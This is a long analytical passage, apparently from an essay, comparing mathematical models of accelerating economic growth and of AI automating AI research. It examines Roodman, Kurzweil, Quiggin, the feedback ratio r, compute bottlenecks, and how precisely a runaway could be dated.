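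Von Foerster and colleagues had fitted a smooth curve. Roodman wanted to allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so he used the kind of mathematics that financial economists use to describe share prices. In his model, output grows at a rate that depends on its size, plus a random shock. The technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), estimates the strength of this feedback at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so when output doubles, its growth rate rises by about 46 per cent.

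He hoped that randomness would make the infinity merely possible, but it remained almost certain. In the model, starting from 2019, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, and the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 16 years on either side. That range does not account for the possibility that the model has the wrong form.

Roodman explains the acceleration with a small example. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 units to 6 and output by a factor of 3 × 3, to 36. In the generation after, each input goes from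 6 to 42, and output rises 49-fold. Economists usually avoid this result, and get steady growth in their models, by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate that investment doesn't affect.

The model fits most of history well, but it fits the last two centuries less well. Roodman repeatedly fitted it to the data up to a given year, then compared the next figure with its predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of those predictions, so growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted from earlier data. The four figures since 1990 were all low compared with the model's predictions.

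On a curve of this kind, the growth rate equals 1 divided by the product of the feedback strength and the years remaining. With 28 years left in 2019, the world economy should have been growing by roughly 6.5 per cent a year. It grew by only about 3.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling in size. To reach the $500 trillion that Roodman's trend line gives for 2037, it would have to grow by an average of about 11 per cent a year from 2019.

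Economists have fitted other curves to similar data. Robin Hanson modelled two million years of output as a sum of ordinary exponentials, each dominating until a faster one overtakes it. He projected another phase in which output doubles within days, but none of his curves reaches infinity at a fixed date. Lee's equations can also produce growth that keeps accelerating without ever becoming infinite. The year 2047 therefore depends on choosing a power law as well as on the data.

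Roodman concludes that growth over the very long run is unstable, and that another economic explosion is possible if the old pattern continues, most plausibly through AI. He does not treat 2047 as a forecast. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, his simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He also points out that economists have no simple theory of why income per person in the United States has grown so steadily, at about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, so this steady growth may be a pause of a century or two in a longer acceleration. That is a fair reason not to dismiss acceleration, but it doesn't show when acceleration might resume.

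### How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil's dates come from a different kind of curve, because his version of the acceleration claim, the law of accelerating returns, treats technological progress as exponential. According to *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity is Near*, he thinks people fail to expect the Singularity because they assume progress will continue at its present pace. He defines the Singularity loosely, as a future period of change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life.

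Kurzweil's central evidence is the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. In the comments under the Australian economist John Quiggin's 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, one of his defenders described his chart of calculations per second per $1,000 over a hundred years. During that time, the machines went from electromechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the exponential trend continued through all four changes.

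Kurzweil extends this trend until computers have the raw capacity of a human brain, then allows more time for the software. He arrives at 2029 for an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do", a phrase quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). For 2045, his 2005 book assumed that $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A world spending $1 trillion a year on computers would then add computing capacity of 10³⁵ calculations per second each year, a billion times the roughly 10²⁶ that Kurzweil estimated for all human brains together.

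In 2026 and 2047 a fitted curve becomes infinite, whereas to get 2045 Kurzweil had to choose a level on an exponential curve that he considered transformative. A different level, or a different estimate of the brain's capacity, would have given a different date. He put the capacity needed to reproduce the brain's functions at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or 10¹⁹ to be more cautious. That thousandfold difference is ten doublings, or 15 to 20 years at the usual pace.

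Computing power per dollar has kept growing exponentially, as Kurzweil predicted. David Honigmann, who reviewed Kurzweil's later book for *The Spectator*, reports that a dollar bought about 12 million computations per second in 2005 and about 48 billion two decades later, a 4,000-fold improvement, or one doubling every 20 months. But for $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by 2045, the price would now have to halve every six months. At the pace of the last two decades, $1,000 would not buy that much until the 2090s.

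Kurzweil expected the pace of growth to increase. Ord found that in 2003 Kurzweil had favoured an equation in which capability A grows in proportion to A log(A). This gives doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent also grows exponentially, as in the series 10, 100, 10,000, 100 million. Kurzweil thought such growth was already visible in the long-run data. The price of computation since 2005 doesn't show it. The amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled every 20 months, which is within the range of 18 to 24 months that people usually gave for Moore's law before then. Better algorithms and higher spending have also made AI systems more powerful, but this price trend doesn't include them.

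A doubly exponential curve never becomes infinite at a finite date, which is partly why Kurzweil chose it. Ord notes in a footnote that Kurzweil, the man most closely associated with the Singularity, considers a literal mathematical singularity unlikely because it is hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, objected that cheap computers do not supply the software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes his view that the software would have to come from understanding the brain in detail, copying brains, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen did not expect enough progress by 2045. He may have been too pessimistic about building an equivalent from scratch, but he was right that the price of computation can't be used to predict when one of these routes will succeed. Kurzweil's date of 2029 therefore depends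 on a separate guess about how many years the software will take.

Kurzweil also appeals to his record. In 2010 he put the accuracy of his past predictions at 86 per cent, though *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates were much lower. Many of his predictions are loosely worded, so the score depends on how generously the grader reads them. Even a high score wouldn't settle much about 2045, because a forecaster can be right about many devices and wrong about when machines will match people. Kurzweil was still confident at 76, when The New Republic's profile *The Prophet* quoted him as saying that the long march toward the Singularity "has become a sprint".

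### S-shaped curves

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis made the most general objection to Kurzweil's method in a chapter of the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. Growth in nature usually follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off as it approaches a limit. The lower part of the curve looks exponential, and in Modis's view Kurzweil mistook it for the whole curve.

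An S-curve and an exponential are almost identical at first. When a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 1 per cent higher. At a tenth of the ceiling the gap is 11 per cent, and at half the ceiling the exponential is twice as high. Modis is therefore right that the early data can't show that the growth will continue, but they also can't show where it will stop. If computing ends up a million times cheaper than today, the two curves will give almost the same forecasts for decades.

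Kurzweil replies that each technology follows its own S-curve, and that a new one takes over when the old one levels off. In 2005 he expected carbon nanotubes to succeed the integrated circuit. They have not, but integrated circuits kept improving for longer than many people expected. John Quiggin (2005) wrote in *Singularity draft review* that the industry's plans covered perhaps another 100-fold increase in computing power, but the computing power a dollar buys has since risen about 4,000-fold.

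Kurzweil said in a radio interview that growth is "limited, but it's not very limiting". His defender in the comments under Quiggin's review cited a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that one kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 10⁵⁰ calculations per second. A thousand dollars now buys about 5 × 10¹³ calculations per second. The physical limit is therefore far above current computing power, but growth may stop much earlier for practical reasons, such as the heat and factory costs that Thorstad raised. Another commenter replied that anyone who accepts that there is a limit is only guessing where it is, which applies to both Kurzweil and Modis.

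Ord argues that a hyperbola will probably stop fitting the data earlier than an exponential would, though not necessarily at a lower level, because most of its growth comes in its last years. Population stopped following its hyperbola around 2000, after growing about tenfold in three centuries. An AI system on a similar curve might improve a thousandfold or a billionfold before it stopped following the curve, and the early part would look the same in both cases.

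### Quiggin's knife-edge

Quiggin took Moore's law seriously but doubted that it would transform the economy. People whose lives revolved around computers felt that technology was racing ahead, while elsewhere progress had slowed to a crawl. The average American spent longer in the car than a generation earlier, and his copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from the United States, as it would have done in his great-grandfather's time. (A commenter objected that publishing contracts were to blame for the delay.)

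He then asked what a thousandfold fall in the cost of computing over twenty years would do. Computers might keep doing much the same things at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to growth would shrink towards zero. Or digital methods might spread through one industry after another, and each would start improving at the pace of Moore's law. This had already happened in communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to about 70 per cent around 1990. He wrote that a few years of 70 per cent growth across the economy would make most current economic calculations irrelevant.

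Whether computing's share of the economy grows or shrinks as computing gets cheaper depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which is the percentage by which people buy more of it when its price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is above one, total spending on computing rises and its share grows. If it is below one, the share shrinks. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because the economy keeps growing at its familiar rate of about 3 per cent only if the elasticity is very close to one.

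The edge is less sharp than the name suggests. With an elasticity of 1.2, a thousandfold fall in price makes spending on computing four times as large. With an elasticity of 0.8, spending falls to a quarter. These are big changes, but they take twenty years, and a small sector that quadruples in that time may still be a modest part of the economy. In 2005 Quiggin judged the elasticity to be a little above one. He was unconvinced that the Singularity was near but wouldn't rule out a burst of very fast growth.

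He has stood by the argument ever since. He reposted the review in 2012 as *Singularity review repost*, with little change, and published it again in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*. The 2026 subtitle jokingly compares superhuman AI to fusion power, since both are "20 years away", but the elasticity argument, which he singled out as the part most relevant to current debate, contains no such date.

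A month later, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), Quiggin applied the argument to the AI boom. The price of using AI models is falling steeply and demand is growing fast, but he asks whether demand is growing fast enough to pay for the data centres. He expects AI to take over the economy if superintelligent agents arrive. If they don't, AI may transform coding and mathematics but leave many other fields largely unchanged. Investors would then lose most of the money they have put into data centres, and construction would stop. He finds this second outcome slightly more plausible but says nobody can tell for sure.

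Quiggin's test concerns what people will pay for, so it can't show whether AI systems are able to improve themselves. But the two questions are connected, because AI research needs enormous computing power, which customers ultimately have to pay for. Weak demand could therefore delay runaway self-improvement even if it were technically possible, and no one could predict that delay from a chart of falling computer prices.

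## Models of AI that speeds up AI research

Historical curves can't show what would happen if AI took over the work of improving AI, because nothing like that happened in the periods they cover. Economists and AI researchers have built models for this case. In most of the recent ones, the amount of computer hardware is fixed and AI improves only software, which includes algorithms, training data and the tools around an AI model. A company can use better software in its next round of research almost at once, whereas a better chip may take years to reach a data centre.

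These models make the dispute over Good's step 4 more precise. One ratio determines whether the gains from each round shrink too quickly, and researchers can at least try to measure that ratio.

### The feedback equation

Most of the models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces technology. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use this version:

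dA/dt = A^(1−b) × E^l

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent l measures the returns to labour. If l is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they duplicate each other's work, l is lower. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of software quality:

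growth rate = E^l / A^b

If b is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves every time the software doubles in quality. Technology had nevertheless grown exponentially. As Ord explains, Jones's answer was that better technology had allowed the population to grow exponentially too.

AI could replace population growth in this account. If new software halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Once AI does all the research, E therefore rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes

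growth rate = c × A^(l−b)

where c is a constant. If l is larger than b, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and A follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. If l is smaller than b, the software keeps improving, but ever more slowly. Economists usually express this condition through the ratio r = l/b. Progress speeds up by itself if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

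The ratio r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 0.5, doubling the workforce leads to only half a doubling of software quality, which adds only half a doubling to the workforce, so the feedback weakens with each round.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a company that has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. The outcome depends on how many papers each later doubling requires. (The last row is extrapolated from the report's figures.)

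| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, if the number triples | Months taken | Papers needed, if the number rises by half | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

When the number of papers triples, r is about 0.63 and each doubling takes longer than the last. When the number rises by half, r is about 1.71 and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The dividing line between slowing and accelerating growth is a doubling of the required work each time the workforce doubles.

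An r below 1 could still bring a period of rapid change. In an example from Forethought, software doubles within a month of AI taking over the research. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Including the first doubling, the software becomes about 30 times better in under a year. This is very roughly how much the most advanced AI systems improve each year today from better software, better hardware and higher spending combined. If r is 3, the same four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

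If r were exactly 1, growth would be exponential. That value would be a remarkable coincidence, but Forethought suggests that people might keep progress roughly exponential anyway, by putting up barriers when it seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow. Many governments did something similar with Covid restrictions.

### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use 1.40 for l and 1.01 for b, which makes r about 1.39. They averaged estimates for three areas of AI research from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Ho and Whitfill had published the year before for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

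With these values l − b is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that the computing power needed to train a given AI system currently halves every 4.5 months because of better software. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total. Software is then improving more than ten times as fast as it does today, so a year's worth of progress at the present rate would take about five weeks.

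A tenfold speed-up in software progress would speed up AI progress as a whole by less than tenfold. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from using more computing power. If so, and if computing power stopped growing, AI as a whole would improve about five times as fast as now, and a year's worth of progress would take about ten weeks.

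The starting pace may be too cautious, however, because the 4.5-month figure reflects the work of human researchers, and AI researchers would be far more numerous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). In one set of research tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands of researchers frontier AI companies now employ. The paper allows for a tenfold error in either direction.

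This estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. Forethought warns that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand people. Even so, Forethought guesses that the doubling time might fall from about six months to one or two when AI takes over the research. If the first doubling took one month and the other figures stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would arrive in about four months.

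The equation that puts a tenfold speed-up at 17 months goes to infinity at 19 months. Chan and colleagues don't predict that this will happen, and they note that the model breaks down in that limit because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. But 17 months is 90 per cent of the way to that point, so the estimate depends on the equation holding for most of the 19 months.

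The value of 1.40 for l is also odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's equation normally limits l to 1 or less, because researchers get in each other's way. The estimate may be high because computing power grew along with the number of researchers and also contributed to progress. If l is 1 and r stays at 1.39, b is 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. So r determines whether progress speeds up, but the pace of the speed-up also depends on the separate values of l and b.

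Davidson and Eth wrote the 2026 paper with 20 others, so it isn't an independent check on their earlier report. Their co-authors include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Where the estimates of r come from

If software and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Forethought cites a survey of many kinds of algorithms, whose efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28 per cent a year. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year over several decades. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. Forethought recommends treating this figure with particular caution, since most programmers don't invent algorithms.

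Epoch AI's estimates use narrower measures. In image recognition, for example, its researchers measured software progress by the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed level of accuracy, and effort by the number of researchers in the field. The table shows the central estimates that Forethought collected from this work.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
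| Linear programming, a standard optimisation method | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Ho and Whitfill later estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and language models. Their central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But the 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, so only the last lies entirely above 1. The intervals also depend on the equation and the measurements being right, and both have problems.

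Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. This count misses work that the researchers borrow from neighbouring fields, which distorts the estimate of r if those fields grow at a different rate. Counting only the staff of AI companies would leave out the academic research that the companies use. Neither count measures changes in the average researcher's productivity.

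Progress is also hard to measure. The estimates track the computing power needed to train a system, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run it. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for the two. More efficient training can also produce a more capable system with the same computing power. In that case, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, which they call potentially questionable.

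The true r could be higher than estimated, because the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after the main training, such as better use of tools. A more capable AI could also be worth more than a larger number of weaker ones. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

However, greater efficiency may not bring every kind of ability. Ord calls the process in these models a "labour explosion", since they mainly describe a growing number of AI workers. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. He suggests that in fields without such checks, AI might fall short of human ability even with unlimited computing power. Software efficiency in a model could therefore go to infinity without the result being a superintelligence.

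Rising computing power is probably the most serious problem for the estimates. It grew rapidly during the period the data cover, and may have helped researchers find some of their best ideas. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers have a lot of computing power but relatively small gains when they have little. If computing power stopped growing, such ideas might become rarer, and r would be lower than in the past.

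Forethought raised the historical estimates of r to account for improvements those estimates leave out, which gave an initial best guess of roughly 1 to 4. It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 by assuming that hardware stays fixed. That range includes both a clear slowdown and an explosion, so the historical record isn't enough to predict which would happen.

Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. Researchers and computing power increased together, so a longer series of the same data still couldn't separate their effects. An experiment could give comparable research teams different amounts of computing power and measure how much progress each team made. Chan and colleagues also want AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people,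 experiments and AI labour, since outsiders can't estimate r properly without those figures.

Even a reliable estimate of r would apply only to present conditions. Economists have tested the equation on growth of a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far faster. The value of r must also fall eventually, because there is a limit to how capable AI can become on a fixed amount of hardware. Like Chalmers, Forethought sees no reason for that limit to lie just above human level. Training the first AI that can do all AI research will probably take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, so it should be possible to make learning much more efficient. Even so, r could drop below 1 long before AI came near the limit.

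### Computing power and tasks that resist automation

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. The equation leaves out this need for computing power, so critics of a software explosion have focused on it.

Their argument resembles one in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. The paper models production as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another. Automation makes some tasks cheap and plentiful, but growth then depends on the essential tasks that remain hard to improve. One task that is hard to automate can slow the whole process, like the hour that nobody can shorten in Thorstad's ten-hour job.

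Davidson applied this kind of model to AI research in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. In his formula, the speed of progress depends on research labour and on computing power for experiments, and a number called ρ measures how well each can substitute for the other. If ρ is 0, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. The further ρ falls below 0, the less extra labour helps. Davidson found that with ρ at −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

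The table applies the same formula to other values of ρ, giving labour and computing power equal weight and holding computing power fixed.

| ρ | Speed-up from 1,000 times as much labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | no limit |

A ρ of −1 would rule out anything like an intelligence explosion. With ρ between −0.2 and 0, a thousandfold larger workforce would speed up research by 10 to 32 times. The large differences in the right-hand column would matter only with a workforce far larger than that.

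A limit on speed also makes the rising difficulty of research more important. If l and b are both 1, ρ is −0.2 and better software does nothing to relieve the shortage of computing power, research can never go more than 32 times as fast as today at a given level of difficulty. But each doubling of software quality makes research harder, which halves the growth rate, so the burst of progress would die down well short of a runaway. After at most five doublings, progress would be no faster than it is now. Those five doublings could take as little as six months, compared with almost two years at the present pace.

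Nobody has measured ρ well. In a passage Davidson quotes, Epoch AI argues that if research needs both labour and computing power, any acceleration would last only until computing power ran short. Epoch AI adds that it knows of no good estimate of how strongly research needs both. In reply to Davidson, a reader objected that the ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson accepted that this pointed to a ρ closer to 0.

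The other uncertainty is whether better software would ease the shortage. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, then software that halves the computing each experiment needs lets them run twice as many on the same chips. But if each experiment has to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, more efficient software doesn't let them run more experiments. Chan and colleagues cite work by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, based on limited data, suggesting that a software explosion is impossible in that case.

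Forethought gives reasons why small experiments may be enough. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A large AI workforce could also fix mistakes in experiments before running them, stop each one as soon as the result was clear, and concentrate on methods that need little computing power. These savings are plausible, but it is easier to predict how a known design will perform at a larger scale than whether a new idea will work there.

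Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Developers have partly solved this problem in mathematics and programming, where a model can generate its own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well because an AI can change a program and measure whether the new version learns faster. It suits biology less well because many answers there come from slow, expensive laboratory work.

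### Adding chips and factories to the loop

In reality, hardware would probably not stay fixed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI could improve software, design better chips, or help to build and run more chip factories. An explosion might come from the first loop alone, from the first two together, or from all three, which the paper calls a "full-stack" intelligence explosion.

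Combining the loops makes acceleration easier. Suppose r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chip technology, so neither loop could accelerate on its own. If AI does both kinds of research, doubling the workforce leads to 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of computing power. Both let a company run more AI researchers, so the workforce grows by 1.2 doublings and progress accelerates. An r below 1 for software therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion that includes hardware.

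Actual returns to hardware research appear to be much higher than in this example. According to Forethought, the price of computing power has historically halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or about five times for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though both figures may be too high. They are based on spending on equipment as well as labour, so they aren't directly comparable with the estimates for software.

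Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek analyse such combinations in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. In their model, progress in one field of research feeds into others. Chan and colleagues report the paper's main conclusion as being that automating software and hardware research fast enough could in principle set off an explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Work that people still have to do slows progress, but the share of such work keeps shrinking.

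This is a reply to the argument from Aghion, Jones and Jones, since the bottleneck they describe lasts only until the task is automated. The reply doesn't show that automation will be fast enough in practice. As Chan and colleagues point out, nobody has data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

### How long each round takes

The feedback equation treats every improvement as if it immediately produced more researchers. In practice, an AI has to find an improvement, and often train a new system, before anyone benefits. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. He estimates it ranges from seconds for changes to the tools around a model, through months for better training methods, to decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips.

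Solomonoff's speed explosion from 1985 depends entirely on generation times getting shorter, with each doubling of computer speed taking half as long as the last:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Suppose instead that no round can take less than six months, because engineers need that long to make and install new chips. The first three rounds take as long as before, but all later rounds take six months each:

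2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + …

This sum has no upper limit, so the speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. The table compares the speeds in the two versions with those of computers whose speed doubles every two years.

| Years from the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a six-month minimum | Speed if every doubling takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
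| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | infinite | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | – | 64 | 4 |
| 10 | – | 65,536 | 32 |

For the first three and a half years, the six-month minimum makes no difference. After that, computer speed doubles every six months instead of every two years. This growth is only exponential, so there is no mathematical singularity. Even so, by year 10, computers are about 2,000 times as fast as they would have been without AI doing the research.

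Ord proves that whenever improvement comes in rounds, capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Rounds of 1 year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on keep getting shorter, but their total length has no limit, so no gain per round is large enough to produce a singularity. Rounds of 1 year, half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to two years, so even adding the same small amount of capability each round produces a singularity.

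Capability can grow faster than exponentially even with a fixed generation time. If it starts at 2 and is squared every six months, it goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and after two and a half years it is above 4 billion. Each round multiplies it by more than the last, but it is finite after every round. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that any fixed delay prevents its version of the feedback equation from reaching infinity.

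The delay also matters for the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate. At ten times today's pace, software would become twice as good about every two weeks. Training a frontier model can now take three months or more. If every improvement required a new three-month training run, each generation of software would have to be about 100 times better than the one before, compared with about 1.6 times at today's pace. The calculation therefore holds only if each generation improves far more than it does now, training becomes much shorter, or most improvements don't require a new training run.

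Forethought thinks training could become shorter. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a company could train a system with the equivalent of ten times the computing power in a third of the time. Competition would encourage shorter training, because a system that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was ready. Developers can also improve an existing model through further training or by giving it better tools.

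Ord doubts that these methods could bring the generation time of the whole process close to zero. An AI might redesign its own tools within seconds, but if the model itself stayed the same, the improvements would soon run out. He expects each loop to take some minimum time, though it could be much less than it takes now.

If he is right, growth would speed up while AI was taking over the research and the rounds were getting shorter. It might then settle into exponential growth much faster than today's, and level off as AI approached a limit of its hardware or methods. Ord thinks this would be dangerous even without a mathematical singularity. If AI research ran ten times as fast as people could do it, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

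## How precisely such a model could date or detect a runaway

Even someone who fully accepted the feedback equation would have trouble using it to date a runaway. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li and colleagues worked out how much one could learn from the equation before and during a runaway. They took their constants from Chan and colleagues, and they call the resulting dates illustrations, not forecasts. They count the dates from the day AI takes over all AI research, and the equation doesn't predict when that will happen.

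### How the date depends on the exponent

In the feedback equation, the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^(l−b). If l − b is positive, A becomes infinite after a time of

1 / ((l − b) × g)

where g is the growth rate at the start. Software that doubles every 4.5 months has a g of 0.154 a month, and the central estimates make l − b equal to 0.39. The end date is therefore 1/(0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months away.

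The calculation by Chan and colleagues reaches infinity at 19 months instead, because it assumes that the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months. In the formula above, 4.5 months describes only the initial pace. Progress speeds up immediately, so the first doubling takes 3.9 months. These two interpretations of the same measurement give dates more than two months apart.

Uncertainty about l − b matters far more. The table keeps b at 1.01 and the starting pace at one doubling every 4.5 months.

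| l − b | r | Time until the curve reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 1.90 | 7 months |
| 0.39 | 1.39 | 16.65 months |
| 0.20 | 1.20 | 32 months |
| 0.10 | 1.10 | 65 months |
| 0.02 | 1.02 | 27 years |
| 0 or less | 1 or less | never |

An error in the starting pace changes the date only in proportion. If software doubled every nine months instead of every 4.5, each date in the table would be twice as far away. But when r is close to 1, a small error in r can move the date by decades. Lowering r from 1.10 to 1.02 moves the date from about five years away to 27, and at 1.00 there is no date. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which run from 1.2 to 1.9, put the date between 7 and 32 months away. Their 90 per cent interval for computer vision gives dates from about six months away to never.

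The true value may well lie in this sensitive region. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two kinds of progress. More capable AI can do a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient AI gets more research out of each unit of computing power on the tasks it already does. In his model, a runaway needs both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. He estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough but that efficiency is on the "knife-edge". A runaway occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations, and uncertainty about the pace of efficiency gains contributes more to that result than all the other unknowns combined.

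### The effect of chance

The formula treats progress as continuous, but discoveries come one at a time and at unpredictable moments. Li and colleagues therefore let improvements arrive at random. In the basic version, each improvement multiplies software quality by the same factor, and the better the software, the sooner the next improvement tends to come. A runaway is still certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but its date now has a spread that depends on the size of the improvements.

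| Effect of each improvement on software quality | Average time to infinity (months) | 5 to 95 per cent range (months) | Chance of infinity within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent better | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | practically zero |
| 10 per cent better | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7 per cent |
| Twice as good | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14 per cent |
| Ten times as good | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20 per cent |

If each improvement adds 1 per cent, software needs about 70 of them to double in quality, and the first takes two days on average. The total time includes so many short waits that the lucky and unlucky ones nearly cancel out. If each improvement is a doubling, the first three waits make up more than half of the expected 19 months, so one unusually long wait can delay the whole process.

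Nobody knows which row applies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the size of an improvement in their model has no direct counterpart in the data. Real AI research has produced many small gains and a few large ones, such as the transformer. Li and colleagues prove that such a mixture makes the date less predictable than equal-sized improvements with the same average date.

### Forecasting from inside a runaway

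As the date approaches, the forecast range narrows in months but stays just as wide relative to the time left, even for someone who knows every constant exactly. This is because what remains after each doubling is the same process with all waits 24 per cent shorter on average. At the start, the expected time left is 19 months, with a range of 9.7 to 31.9. After five doublings, it is 4.9 months, with a range of 2.5 to 8.3, so the top of the range is still more than three times the bottom.

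In this model, a month without an improvement doesn't make one more likely the next month, so it pushes the expected date back by a month.

Suppose a government needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time. Li and colleagues calculate that, if improvements come as doublings, it has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. Their starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months is already faster than that, so the government would have to start preparing before AI had taken over the research.

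### An infinite average wait

These ranges assume that r is known. To allow for uncertainty, Li and colleagues used a probability distribution for r that matches the 90 per cent interval for computer vision. Under that distribution, a runaway has a 74 per cent chance of happening. If it does happen, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15 per cent chance of more than five years and a 7.4 per cent chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite, even when the cases without a runaway are excluded.

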